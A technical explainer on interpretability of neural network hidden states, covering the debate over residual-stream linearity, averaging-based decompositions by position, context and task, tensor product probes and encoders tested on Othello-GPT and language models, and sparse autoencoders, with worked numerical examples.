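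The layer where a probe performs best may only carry forward what earlier layers wrote, so Palit and colleagues built their graphs at the layer where the average score of positive examples rises most steeply. For toxicity in Gemma this was layer 22, but the two features that best predicted the score, which detect insults and swear words, came from the first transcoder layer. The steep rise may therefore show where the model amplifies a signal that originated earlier.

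### Does the architecture favour linear features?

The hidden state h is exactly the sum of all earlier outputs, but each block computes its output nonlinearly from what is already in the stream. Adding a vector v at one layer therefore changes every later contribution, and the final hidden state generally doesn't move by v or by any simple function of v. Researchers often call the residual stream linear because the sum is exact, and cite this as a reason to trust probes and interventions that add a vector to h. John Hewitt disputes this in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*.

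Suppose the hidden state is a single number x, and a later block adds max(0, x − 3) to it. Raising x from 1 to 2 raises the result by 1, but raising x from 3 to 4 raises it by 2. The result is always an exact sum, but the effect of adding 1 to x depends on the starting value of x.

Hewitt also points out that a network without residual connections has an equally exact sum, in which the latest output has a weight of one and all earlier outputs have a weight of zero, so exactness alone is worth little. This is a weaker objection to attribution, because a transformer's sum can divide a score among layers, which a sum with one nonzero term can't do.

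Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture forces features to be linear. They assume that blocks add their outputs to the stream, that attention heads copy information through fixed matrices, and that the output layer computes each token's score linearly. They call a feature communicable if it occurs in several contexts and some fixed linear readout recovers its value in all of them. According to their theorem, every communicable feature lies in a subspace that stays the same across contexts.

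If a readout w gives the same number in two contexts, the hidden states can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The readout therefore depends only on the hidden state's component along the fixed direction w.

This result is correct but weaker than it sounds, because the definition already assumes that a linear readout works. The theorem doesn't show that a feature the model computes must be communicable. It also gives a reading direction, whereas a sum of feature terms needs a writing direction, and the two can differ even when the readout is perfect. The proof doesn't rule out a writing direction that changes between contexts.

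The two sides also agree on more than their titles suggest. Saurez and colleagues prove that normalisation turns a fixed direction into another fixed direction but divides the feature's strength by the spread of the whole vector, and Hewitt gives this dependence on the spread as one reason for calling the stream nonlinear. Both also accept that the output layer is linear in the last hidden state, so adding v after the final normalisation changes each token's score by a fixed amount. Saurez and colleagues present this as the theoretical basis for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to h. But when researchers steer at a middle layer, the change passes through nonlinear blocks, and Hewitt's objection applies.

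One experiment by Saurez and colleagues even supports his caution. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the linear output layer. In one run, the model was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same hidden states was right only about 20% of the time. In other runs, the numbers formed a circular pattern and the probe succeeded. When the component that reads h is nonlinear, as the MLP blocks in an ordinary transformer are, the model may or may not make a feature linearly readable.

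This makes the claim that transformers are "interpretable by design" hard to defend for features in the middle layers. In Othello-GPT, neurons in layers 5 and 6 use disc ownership to compute legal moves, and the theorem doesn't require the information those neurons use to be represented linearly. Hewitt suggests that residual connections may make additive solutions easier to find during training. That could explain why ownership is represented linearly anyway.

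## Splitting a hidden state by averaging over inputs

Splitting h into a sum over layers shows where each part came from, but a single part can contain information about many features. Averaging over inputs instead produces terms that each correspond to a named factor.

### The procedure

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, used two factors: a token's position and its context, by which they mean the whole sequence that contains it. They took about 6,400 sequences of equal length and split each hidden state at a given layer into

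h = mean + position term + context term + remainder

The mean is the average hidden state over all tokens in all sequences. The position term is the average over all contexts at a given position, minus the mean. The context term is the average over all positions in a given context, minus the mean.

This example does the calculation for one entry of h, with two contexts and two positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average | Context term |
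|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 2 | 4 | 3 | −3 |
| Context B | 6 | 12 | 9 | +3 |
| Average | 4 | 8 | 6 | |
| Position term | −2 | +2 | | |

For context A at position 1, the mean and the two terms add up to 6 − 2 − 3 = 1. The actual value is 2, so the remainder is +1. The remainder is −1 for context A at position 2, −1 for context B at position 1, and +1 for context B at position 2. These remainders are the interaction. They are nonzero because the value rises by 2 from position 1 to position 2 in context A but by 6 in context B.

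The four values have a variance of (16 + 4 + 0 + 36)/4 = 14. The position terms have a variance of 4, the context terms 9 and the remainders 1, which also add up to 14. The interaction therefore accounts for 1/14, or about 7%, of the variance. The variances add because each context occurs equally often at each position, which makes the cross terms cancel. For a whole vector, we compute the variances for each entry and add them up over the entries.

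Statisticians call this method two-way analysis of variance, or ANOVA. It also has a precedent in neuroscience, where *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* averages recordings of brain cells over trials and some of the task's parameters.

### What the arithmetic guarantees

This split works for any table of numbers, so the evidence about the model comes from the size of the remainder and from the structure of the terms and the remainder.

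Some of that structure also comes from the arithmetic. Each factor's terms sum to zero because we subtracted the mean. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) shows that this centring makes the terms unique. Without it, we could add any vector to all the position terms and subtract it from all the context terms without changing the sum. Terms for different factors are also uncorrelated across a balanced set of inputs. They can still be parallel, as they must be in the example, where h has only one entry, so finding that they are perpendicular would tell us something about the model.

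The size of the interaction depends on the scale of measurement. In the example, the value doubles from position 1 to position 2 in both contexts, so taking logarithms first reduces the interaction from 7% to zero. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) applies the split to a language model's outputs, with the fact and the task used to test it as the factors. On the log-probability of the correct answer, their interaction explained 21% to 23% of the variance in the post-trained models. On raw probabilities, it explained 41% in the final model. Hidden states have a similar problem, because layer normalisation rescales each one, which can create or remove an interaction.

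The same study tested the interaction for statistical significance and rejected the purely additive model at every training checkpoint, although the interaction's share was only about 4% early on. With enough data, such a test detects interactions too small to matter, so the share is more informative.

When each combination of factors has only one hidden state, the remainder also contains everything else that varies. In Song and Zhong's data, each position in each context holds one particular token, and information about that token goes into the remainder. They say the remainder is "not negligible" and leave most of it unstudied. Their results therefore don't show that position and context are nearly enough to reconstruct h.

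### Position and context in older language models

Song and Zhong studied models released between 2018 and 2023. In GPT-2, with 512 positions and a width of 768, the position terms could have spanned 511 dimensions, but they mostly lay in about 11 and traced a smooth spiral. The context terms clustered by topic. On web text, context terms from the same document had an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for those from different documents. Position and context terms were nearly perpendicular, with a similarity of 0.05, below Song and Zhong's random baseline of roughly 0.1.

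Llama 2 fits this description less well. Its position terms also lay in about nine dimensions, but their similarity to the context terms was 0.19 on web text and 0.32 on Wikipedia text. They were also much smaller relative to the hidden states. On web text, Song and Zhong measured their relative size, averaged over layers, as 0.14 for Llama 2 and 0.84 for GPT-2. These figures compare the spread of the position terms along their strongest direction with the spread of the centred hidden states along theirs, so they are not shares of variance. In GPT-2, the relative size fell from 1.00 at the embedding to 0.08 at the last layer, which the average does not show.

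The difference probably arises because GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the embedding, while Llama 2 builds position into the comparison of tokens inside each attention block. But a model can develop position terms without built-in position encoding. In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) continued training a small Llama-style model with its position encoding removed, then averaged its hidden states at each position over 32,000 texts of equal length. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinct position terms, but by the seventh layer all positions did.

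The later terms seem to depend on the early ones. When Dong and colleagues removed the position terms of the first four tokens from attention, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 7.6 to over 1,000. Removing the terms of the next 250 or so tokens raised it only to 10.2.

### An interaction that contained the prediction

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, used averaging to test an additive claim directly. They trained a six-layer transformer of width 128 on sequences from three Markov chains over six tokens. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token, and each chain had its own table of these probabilities. Yan and colleagues call the chain that produced a sequence its task. To predict well, the model has to work out the task and combine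 it with the current token.

There are 18 cells, one for each combination of the three tasks and six tokens. The table shows the results at the end of the sequence, where the model has had the most evidence about the task. For comparison, the last row shows results for a model trained on rolls of biased dice, where the next roll does not depend on the current one.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
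|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov: variance within cells, share of total | 3.7% | 7.1% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Markov: interaction, share of variance between cells | <0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |
| Dice: interaction, share of variance between cells | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

The task and token together nearly determine the hidden state at every layer. In the Markov model, the task and token terms are almost perfectly additive in the early layers, but by the last layer their interaction accounts for half of the differences between cells (combinations of task and token).

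To find out what the interaction contained, Yan and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts h from the task, the current token and the model's output logits (the scores that softmax turns into probabilities). Together, these three explained 92% to 97% of the variance in h at every layer. Yan and colleagues conclude that the late layers contain no genuine interaction between task and token, only components that help predict the next token.

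This result partly just renames the interaction, because the correct logits themselves depend jointly on task and token, as each chain has different probabilities after each token. The regression therefore identifies the interaction but doesn't remove it. The dice model is consistent with this, since its predictions need only the task and it has almost no interaction. The result is still informative, because an unconstrained interaction would require (3 − 1) × (6 − 1) = 10 extra fitted numbers per entry of h, and the logits provide only six. It is least informative at the last layer, where the model computes the logits from the same hidden state that the regression predicts.

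Whether an effect counts as an interaction depends on which factors we choose. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that each contained three months. For January, March and May, the right answer is July, because it is as far after May as March is after January. They varied the months independently and split the last token's hidden state into terms for single months, pairs of months and all three together.

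The terms for single months cannot contain the interval between the first two months. For any fixed first month, all 12 intervals occur equally often, so averaging cancels their effects. Arora and colleagues found the interval in the interaction of the first two months, whose share of the variance peaked at layer 15. The three-way interaction grew sharply around layers 17 and 18, where it began to be organised by the answer. If they had used the interval as a factor, it would have had its own term, just as the labels "mine" and "yours" give disc ownership a term in Othello-GPT.

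### Shares that overlap

In a regression on correlated predictors, the shares no longer add up to the total. Suppose that h has one entry, h = x + y, where x and y each have a variance of 1. There are at least three ways to measure how much x explains:

| Measure | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| R² of x alone | 50% | 80% |
| Rise in R² when x joins y | 50% | 20% |
| Partial R² of x | 100% | 100% |

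With a correlation of 0.6, h has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2. Its covariance with x is 1.6, so x alone explains 1.6² = 2.56 of the 3.2, or 80%. By symmetry y also explains 80%, so the two shares add up to 160%. Each uniquely explains 20%, and the remaining 60% could be attributed to either.

Partial R² is the share of what the other predictors leave unexplained:

partial R² = (R² of all − R² without x) / (1 − R² without x)

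It is 100% here because x explains everything that y does not.

Yan and colleagues report a last-layer partial R² of 0.86 for the logits, about 0.73 for the current token and about 0.42 for the task. These values add up to 2.01, so they can't be shares of one total. The logits overlap with the other predictors, with an R² of 0.36 between task and logits and 0.35 between token and logits. The R² between task and token is only 0.028, so the regression can separate those two well.

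The task's partial R² falls from about 0.7 in layers 2 and 3 to 0.42 in the last layer. By then the logits supply some of the same information, so the drop doesn't mean that the model no longer represents the task. The task terms are most distinct from the prediction in the middle layers, which suggests extracting them there.

### Balanced samples

Factors are often correlated in natural data. In Othello, D3 is more often empty early in the game than late. Suppose that one entry of h is perfectly additive, rising by 4 from early to late and by 6 when D3 is occupied, and that we have eight positions:

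| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| D3 empty | 1 (three positions) | 5 (one position) |
| D3 occupied | 7 (one position) | 11 (three positions) |

The plain average is 2.5 for early positions and 9.5 for late ones, a difference of 7 instead of 4. For D3 the difference is 8 instead of 6. The same mixing affects a difference of class means when features are correlated. The stage of the game appears to explain 64% of the variance and D3 84%, and a remainder of 25% is left even though the factors don't interact.

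One solution is to average within each cell first and then give all cells equal weight, as Yan and colleagues do. Another is to regress h on both factors at once. Both recover the differences of 4 and 6 here, but neither can replace the missing data when a cell has no inputs. A regression fills the gap by assuming that the terms add, which is the hypothesis we want to test.

Arora and colleagues note that the number of prompts needed for full balance grows exponentially with the number of factors. Varying three months requires 12³ = 1,728 prompts for each wording. An Othello board with three possible contents on each of 64 squares would have about 3 × 10³⁰ cells, most of which no legal game could fill. A balanced split of Othello-GPT's hidden states can therefore cover only a few squares at a time.

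### Enough inputs per cell

Noise in the average for each cell (one word used as one class) looks like interaction. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the hidden states of words such as "walk" into a term for the word, a term for its class (noun or verb) and an interaction. It uses six language models and 78 words, each with at least ten uses as a noun and ten as a verb. The surrounding text accounts for 56% to 72% of the variance. If that share is 60%, averaging ten uses leaves noise equal to 6% of the variance in each cell, and about half of that noise ends up in the interaction. The split would therefore show an interaction of about 3% even if there were no real one.

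Houghton and colleagues avoid this by dividing the uses of each word into two halves and computing every term once from each half. They measure a term's size as the dot product of its two estimates. The noise in the two estimates is independent, so it cancels on average.

Across the results for nouns and verbs and those for grammatical role (subject or object), the interaction accounted for 2% to 8% of all variance and the class term for 1% to 3%. If we exclude variance from the surrounding text and count only differences between cells, the interaction's share for nouns and verbs at the last layer is 10% to 25%, so a reported share is hard to interpret without knowing which variance it is a share of.

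A small share can still contain a feature that probes can detect. In the largest Pythia model, Houghton and colleagues removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general. Probes fitted to one word at a time still distinguished that word's noun uses from its verb uses with 94% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

Outliers can also distort the shares, because variance depends on squared distances. Houghton and colleagues divide each entry of h by its standard deviation, since a few entries in language models vary far more than the rest. Song and Zhong leave out the first token of each sequence, which attracts an unusual amount of attention. Othello-GPT would need a similar precaution because its hidden states are much longer at the first move than later. That move alone would account for about three-quarters of the total squared length over a 60-move game, making the term for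 the move number look far more important than it is for the rest of the game.

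## Finding structure shared by many probe directions

Linear probes for Othello-GPT give one direction for each combination of 64 squares and 3 contents, or 192 in all. This list doesn't show which directions share a square, such as "D3 mine" and "D3 yours", or a content, such as "D3 mine" and "E3 mine". Terms computed by averaging don't show this either. If the model builds its terms from shared parts, a decomposition needs only 64 vectors for squares, 3 for contents and a rule for combining them. The decomposition could then also predict the term for a square and content that never occurred together in the data.

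### Roles, fillers and binding

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed such a rule to explain how neural networks could store sentences, trees and other symbolic structures. A tensor product representation splits a structure into roles (positions) and fillers (what occupies them). On an Othello board, the squares are the roles and their contents are the fillers. Each role and filler has its own vector.

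Adding these vectors would lose information, because a board with my disc on D3 and yours on E3 would have the same sum as a board with the two discs swapped. Smolensky therefore first binds each filler to its role with an outer product, a table of the products of every entry of one vector with every entry of the other, and then adds up the tables for all the squares.

Suppose that the vectors are (1, 0) for D3, (1, 1) for E3, (1, 2) for "mine" and (3, 0) for "yours":

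| Binding | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| D3 mine | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |
| E3 yours | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Sum | (4, 2) | (3, 0) |

With the discs swapped, the rows of the sum would be (4, 2) and (1, 2), so the two boards are now distinguishable.

To read back D3's content, we weight the two rows so that D3's contribution stays and E3's cancels. The weights (1, −1) do this because their dot product is 1 with D3's vector and 0 with E3's. The first row minus the second is (1, 2), which is "mine". For E3, the weights (0, 1) give the second row, (3, 0), which is "yours". Smolensky proves that this works exactly whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. That requires vectors with at least as many entries as there are roles.

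A method that takes less computation uses the role vector itself as the weights. For D3, this gives the first row, (4, 2), which is useless here because it is "mine" plus "yours". The method works cleanly only when the role vectors are perpendicular. In the two-sensor example of Haufe and colleagues, the writing direction is (1, 0) but the reading direction is (1, −1).

A hidden state is a list of numbers, not a table, so researchers usually add a linear map W and a constant b:

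h ≈ W(sum of the outer products) + b

Since W acts on each outer product separately, this is still a sum with one term per square. The tensor product adds the requirement that the terms share parts.

### A probe made of squares and contents

Lee and colleagues built this structure into a probe for Othello-GPT. The probe has three sets of weights: a vector r for each square, a vector f for each content (mine, yours or empty), and a linear map M that turns the hidden state into a table B. The score for a given content on a given square is

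score = sum over i and j of rᵢ × Bᵢⱼ × fⱼ

and a softmax over the three contents gives the prediction, as in an ordinary probe.

Each entry Bᵢⱼ is the dot product of h with a fixed vector Mᵢⱼ. The score is therefore w · h, where

w = sum over i and j of rᵢ × fⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

This is therefore also a linear probe, and it cannot read anything that an ordinary linear probe could not. However, its 192 weight vectors are all built from the same 64 square vectors, 3 content vectors and map.

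The probe reached 99% accuracy at the seventh of the model's eight layers with 52 entries per square vector and 2 per content vector. Lee and colleagues also tested whether any compression of the ordinary probe would do as well. They used a truncated singular value decomposition, which replaces the 192 × 512 matrix of probe weights with the closest matrix of a lower rank k, written as the product of a 192 × k matrix and a k × 512 matrix.

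| Probe | Number of weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 192 separate directions | 192 × 512 = 98,304 | 99% |
| Tensor product probe | 64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582 | 99% |
| Ordinary probe cut to rank 80 | about 56,300 | 85% |
| Ordinary probe cut to rank 120 | about 84,500 | 99% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that their probe found structure beyond low rank, but their comparison supports this less strongly than it appears to. Some of an ordinary probe's weights are redundant because a shared offset doesn't change the softmax output. Two vectors per square are enough, which comes to 128 × 512 = 65,536 weights, so the tensor product probe has about 14% fewer weights, not 42% fewer. The low-rank probe was also at a disadvantage because it was cut down after training, while the tensor product probe was trained under its own constraint. At equal size, the tensor product probe could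 also use up to 52 × 2 = 104 dimensions of h, compared with 80 for the low-rank probe. A fairer comparison would use a low-rank probe trained from scratch with 104 dimensions.

The weight vectors w calculated from the tensor product probe closely matched those of separately trained linear probes. After centring, their cosine similarities were close to 1 when the square vectors had 64 entries and still high when they had 56.

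A match at 64 entries is always possible, whatever the model has learned. With that many entries, each square vector can be 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. Each square then has its own row of B, which contains two numbers that no other square uses. Two numbers per square are enough for three contents, so the full-size probe can express any 64 three-way linear classifiers, including the ordinary probes.

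Lee and colleagues confirmed this with a variant that has separate vectors for rows and columns. At full size, its eight row vectors were nearly perpendicular and of equal length, as they would be if they only numbered the rows. This variant has 65,670 weights, slightly more than an ordinary probe has after its redundant weights are removed.

With only one number per square, each content's score would be that number times a constant, so the content with the middle constant could never have the highest score. The requirement of at least two entries per content vector therefore follows from the arithmetic and isn't evidence about Othello-GPT.

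### Does the probe recover the shape of the board?

When the square vectors are below full size, the squares have to share dimensions, and how they share them could reflect the board's layout. This is relevant to Yuan and Søgaard's objection that separate probes can't show which squares are next to each other. Lee and colleagues compared the 52-entry square vectors with those of two control probes.

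The first control trained the probe on boards whose squares were filled independently at random, which shows how much geometry the probe's design produces by itself. The second control kept the real board positions but replaced Othello-GPT's hidden states with artificial ones. It assigned a random vector to each of the 192 combinations of square and content, and represented each board as the sum of its 64 vectors. Any geometry here must come from the probe's design or from regularities in the positions, such as neighbouring squares often having the same owner.

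Both control probes also reached 99% accuracy on their own data, even though the artificial hidden states in the second control are a sum of unrelated terms with no shared parts. Evidence that a model builds its terms from squares and contents therefore has to come from the geometry, not from high accuracy with few weights.

For each square with n neighbours on the board, Lee and colleagues took the n squares whose vectors were most similar to its own. About 60% of these were true neighbours, compared with about 11% expected by chance, and most of the rest were on the same row, column or diagonal. The controls returned many more unrelated squares.

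They then grouped all 2,016 pairs of squares by how many rows and columns apart they are, and used each group's average cosine similarity to predict the similarity of every pair in it:

| Data for the probe | R² |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's hidden states | 0.54 |
| Real positions, a random vector for each square and content | 0.24 |
| Random, independent contents | 0.03 |

The last value is the one expected by chance, because averages for 63 groups explain about 3% of the variance in 2,016 unrelated numbers. So the design of the probe contributes almost nothing to the result, and regularities in the positions explain a substantial part of it, but not all.

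However, the 0.54 depends partly on how the probe was trained. We can stretch or rotate all the square vectors and change M to compensate, which leaves every score the same. In the toy example, replacing (1, 0) and (1, 1) with (1, 0) and (0, 1) would lower the cosine similarity between the two squares from 0.71 to 0 without changing any score. The comparison with the controls is still useful, but it would be stronger if it held across several training runs and penalties.

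The extra geometry could also come from something other than the board terms, such as information about which discs have just flipped. Othello-GPT's hidden states contain this information, and flips run along lines. The artificial hidden states contain only the contents of the squares, so the second control can't rule this out.

Edits based on the probe did change the predicted moves, but Lee and colleagues claim only that the known linear directions can be factored into shared parts. They do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products, has separate subspaces for squares and colours, or natively stores the board in this form.

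### Rebuilding the hidden state

A probe predicts labels from h and can succeed while ignoring most of h. An encoder instead reconstructs h from the labels, so its error measures the size of the remainder. The encoder also learns writing directions, because its term for a role and filler is the vector that the pair adds to h.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained encoders of the form h ≈ W(sum of the outer products) + b. They kept the network under study fixed and adjusted the role vectors, the filler vectors, W and b to minimise the squared error.

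The first experiments used small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single hidden state, trained to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens. The roles were the positions and the fillers were the 20 possible tokens. The encoders reached an average R² of 0.94 over six networks. When the rebuilt hidden state replaced the real one, the second half of the network produced the whole sequence correctly 99.97% of the time. In one reversing network, R² was only 0.83 but every output from the rebuilt state was correct, so the missing 17% of the variance wasn't needed for the task.

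The experiments on larger models used 29,645 sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", covering every combination of 77 occupations as subject and object with 5 verbs. The roles were subject, verb and object. For language models, the encoder had to rebuild the last layer's hidden state at the full stop.

| Model | Type | R² on test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding model | 0.94 |
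| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding model | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding model | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language model | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language model | 0.64 |

Embedding models are trained to summarise a text in one vector. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is weaker for language models because these models are not trained to represent a whole sentence in the hidden state at its full stop.

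The subject, verb and object determine the whole sentence, and therefore the whole hidden state, so the missing 26% to 36% can't be information about anything else. It must be interaction between the three words or a shortcoming of the fitted encoder. The encoder is probably responsible for some of it, at least for the embedding models, because Zhang and McCoy got values of 0.96 to 0.99 for them in a further experiment with the same settings but slightly fewer sentences.

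These encoders also have the full-size problem. There are 3 roles and 82 different words, while the role vectors have 4 entries and the word vectors 128 or 256. The outer products can therefore all be linearly independent, in which case W can map them to any terms, including unrelated vectors for "chef" as a subject and "chef" as an object. A high R² supports the claim that h is a sum of one term per role, but not that the terms share parts. Because the sentences include every combination equally often, averaging over them would have given the best possible terms directly.

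### Calculating a probe instead of training one

If an encoder describes how a model writes a feature into h, it should also be possible to work out how to read it. Zhang and McCoy do this in three steps:

1. Subtract b from h and apply an approximate inverse of W, which gives an estimate of the summed outer products.
2. Apply the weights that keep one role and cancel the others, as in the toy example. This gives an estimate of the filler's vector.
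3. Take the dot product of this estimate with the vector of every possible filler. The highest score is the prediction.

All three steps are linear, so they combine into a single weight vector per filler, giving an ordinary linear probe. One encoder supplies the probes for every role. Training the encoder requires labels, and Zhang and McCoy tune the penalty in the approximate inverse on 128 hidden states, but the probes themselves are never trained to classify anything.

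The following results are a selection. GRUs and LSTMs are recurrent networks with extra components that control what they remember.

| Model | Label | Trained probe | Calculated probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma | Subject | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| ModernBERT | Subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| ModernBERT | Object | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| GRU, reversing | Sixth token | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GRU, reversing | First token | 58.7% | 57.3% |
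| LSTM, copying | Fifth token | 85.1% | 71.7% |
| LSTM, reversing | First token | 65.9% | 75.6% |

The calculated probes often score close to the trained ones, and they tend to do badly at the same positions. This is good evidence that the encoder's terms and the trained probes describe the same features. But the gaps of ten points or more show that the encoder misses information a trained probe can use. In the last row the calculated probe scores higher, which can only happen if the trained probe was not the best linear probe available.

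In the reversing GRU, a trained linear probe finds the first token only 58.7% of the time, yet the network reproduces the whole sequence 99.96% of the time from a hidden state rebuilt as a sum of terms. So the sum contains the first token in a form that the network can use but the linear probe mostly can't. Similarly, 27 is exactly 20 + 7, but no linear function of a number gives its last digit. A failed linear probe is therefore not enough to reject an additive decomposition, because terms can add up exactly and still be hard to separate linearly, especially when they share a direction and differ in size.

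### Combinations the encoder has not seen

We can test whether terms share parts by training the encoder without some combinations and checking how well it predicts them. If the encoder has seen "chef" only as an object, it can correctly predict "chef" as a subject only if the model represents the two in related ways.

Zhang and McCoy held out seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. On sentences with at least one of these new pairings of noun and role, the average R² for the three embedding models was 0.95, compared with 0.97 on other test sentences. If a noun's subject and object vectors were unrelated, the encoder would have had no basis for these predictions. The result therefore supports shared structure much more directly than the overall fit does. Zhang and McCoy did not report the same test for the language models.

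They also held out one token at each position for the recurrent networks. The rebuilt hidden states still led to a correct output for 94% of sequences with a new token-position combination, ranging from 82% for the copying GRU to 100% for the two simplest networks. This evidence is weaker because, as McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a decoder could place an unfamiliar token by elimination. If five of six tokens have been placed, the last one must go in the remaining position. With n new combinations in a sequence, elimination and guessing could be right in up to 1 in n! cases, which is 100% for one, 50% for two and 17% for three. Almost nine in ten randomly drawn sequences with at least one held-out combination would have exactly one.

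McCoy and colleagues therefore tested sequences with more new combinations. Their encoders did clearly better than this baseline for most of the small networks, for the full stops in seven language models, and for GPT-OSS-20B on five tasks in logic, programming and language, but not on a sixth task in arithmetic. They also checked the test on artificial codes with known structure. As intended, the encoders generalised when the code combined roles and fillers systematically and failed when every role-filler pair had its own unrelated vector.

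None of these studies reports the equivalent test for Othello-GPT. It would mean fitting an encoder without any positions in which, say, F5 is mine, and then checking its prediction for the "F5 is mine" term. The encoder would also need terms for the move number and recent flips, or their contributions would end up in the remainder.

### Choosing the roles

All these methods require the researcher to guess the structure first. For Othello, squares and contents are an obvious choice. For a sentence, the roles could be word positions, grammatical functions or something without a name.

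The choice of roles determines which sets of pairs have different sums. Smolensky gives the example of storing the pairs ab and cd at the same time. If the roles are "first" and "second", the sum is the same as for ad and cb. If a has the role "followed by b" and c has the role "followed by d", the two sums differ.

A wrong guess about the roles can show up as a poor fit. McCoy and colleagues compared five sets of roles on GRUs that reverse lists of up to six letters. Roles that give a letter's position from both ends let the network produce the correct output at least 99.98% of the time in all ten training runs. Counting from the right did nearly as well, but counting from the left did poorly, although it provides just as many roles. Roles based on the neighbouring letters did worse than positions from both ends, despite offering 729 roles instead of 21, so having more parameters to adjust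 doesn't by itself produce a better fit.

A successful guess shows that the proposed roles are sufficient, not that the model uses all of them. For example, positions counted from both ends include the position from the left, so an encoder given both can also fit a model that uses only the position from the left. McCoy and colleagues note that one could test for this by removing distinctions until the fit gets worse, but they do not do so. For their most varied sentences, word positions worked better than grammatical functions, which suggests that the hidden state at the full stop mainly stores word order. If they had tried only grammatical functions, the weaker fit could have been mistaken for evidence that the hidden state is not a sum of terms.

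In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) reduced the guesswork by having the encoder learn the roles. They applied it to a recurrent network trained on SCAN, a task of translating short commands into sequences of actions, and the learned structure closely approximated the network's hidden states. The method still assumes that the hidden state consists of fillers bound to roles, and researchers must interpret the learned roles themselves.

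## Finding the terms without labels

Linear probes, averages and tensor product encoders require a researcher to name the features in advance, so they can't find a term nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of vectors, called its dictionary, from the hidden states alone, and rebuilds each h from a few of them. Board games are again useful for checking whether the vectors match anything the model represents, because the true state of the board is known.

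### How a sparse autoencoder splits h

The autoencoder's encoder gives every vector in the dictionary a strength, and its decoder adds up the vectors in those proportions:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · (h − b) + cᵢ)

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, eᵢ and cᵢ are the encoder's weights and offset for unit i, and dᵢ is a decoder vector of length 1. Each unit is called a latent, with eᵢ as its reading direction and dᵢ as its writing direction.

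Training leaves the model alone and adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The dictionary usually has many more vectors than h has entries. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used 4,096 or 8,192 vectors for Othello-GPT, where h has 512 entries. Without the penalty, there would be endless ways to rebuild h perfectly. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero.

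For a small example, let h = (4, 5) and b = (1, 1), so that h − b = (3, 4). The dictionary has three latents:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Offset | Strength | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | −0.5 | max(0, −1.5) = 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | −0.5 | max(0, −2.5) = 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1.5, 1.5) | −6 | max(0, 4.5) = 4.5 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Only latent 3 is active, so the reconstruction of h is (1, 1) + 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.7, 4.6). The squared error is 0.25, so with λ = 1 the loss is 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75. A strength of 5 would rebuild h exactly but give a loss of 5. The penalty therefore makes strengths slightly too small, a side effect called shrinkage.

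Suppose the model built this hidden state from two terms, 3 × (1, 0) for my disc on D3 and 4 × (0, 1) for my disc on E3. Latents 1 and 2 have exactly the right writing directions, and this encoder activates the correct one when only one of the discs is present. When both are present, the lowest possible loss with latents 1 and 2 is 0.5 + 6 = 6.5, at strengths of 2.5 and 3.5. Latent 3 gives a lower loss, so if the two discs often occur together, training favours a latent for the pair, even though the model has no separate term for it.

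Sparsity is a particular worry for Othello because a board late in the game holds about 60 discs, so even a perfect list of terms for the squares isn't sparse. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that latents are active far more often in an Othello model than in language models, and more often as the board fills up.

### Nine features out of 180

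In an early test in 2024, which Cao and colleagues cite, researchers trained an autoencoder with 1,024 latents on an Othello model and looked for single latents that could classify a square as mine, yours or empty with an AUROC above 0.9. Linear probes passed this threshold for 180 of the 192 combinations of square and content, all except those for the four centre squares. The autoencoder's latents passed it for only nine, all for empty squares, which are the easy case.

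The number rose to 33 when the researchers tried earlier layers and stopped forcing the encoder and decoder to share weights. Their Othello model was also much weaker than the original, and about 5% of its predictions were illegal moves, although another group informally reported similar results with the original model.

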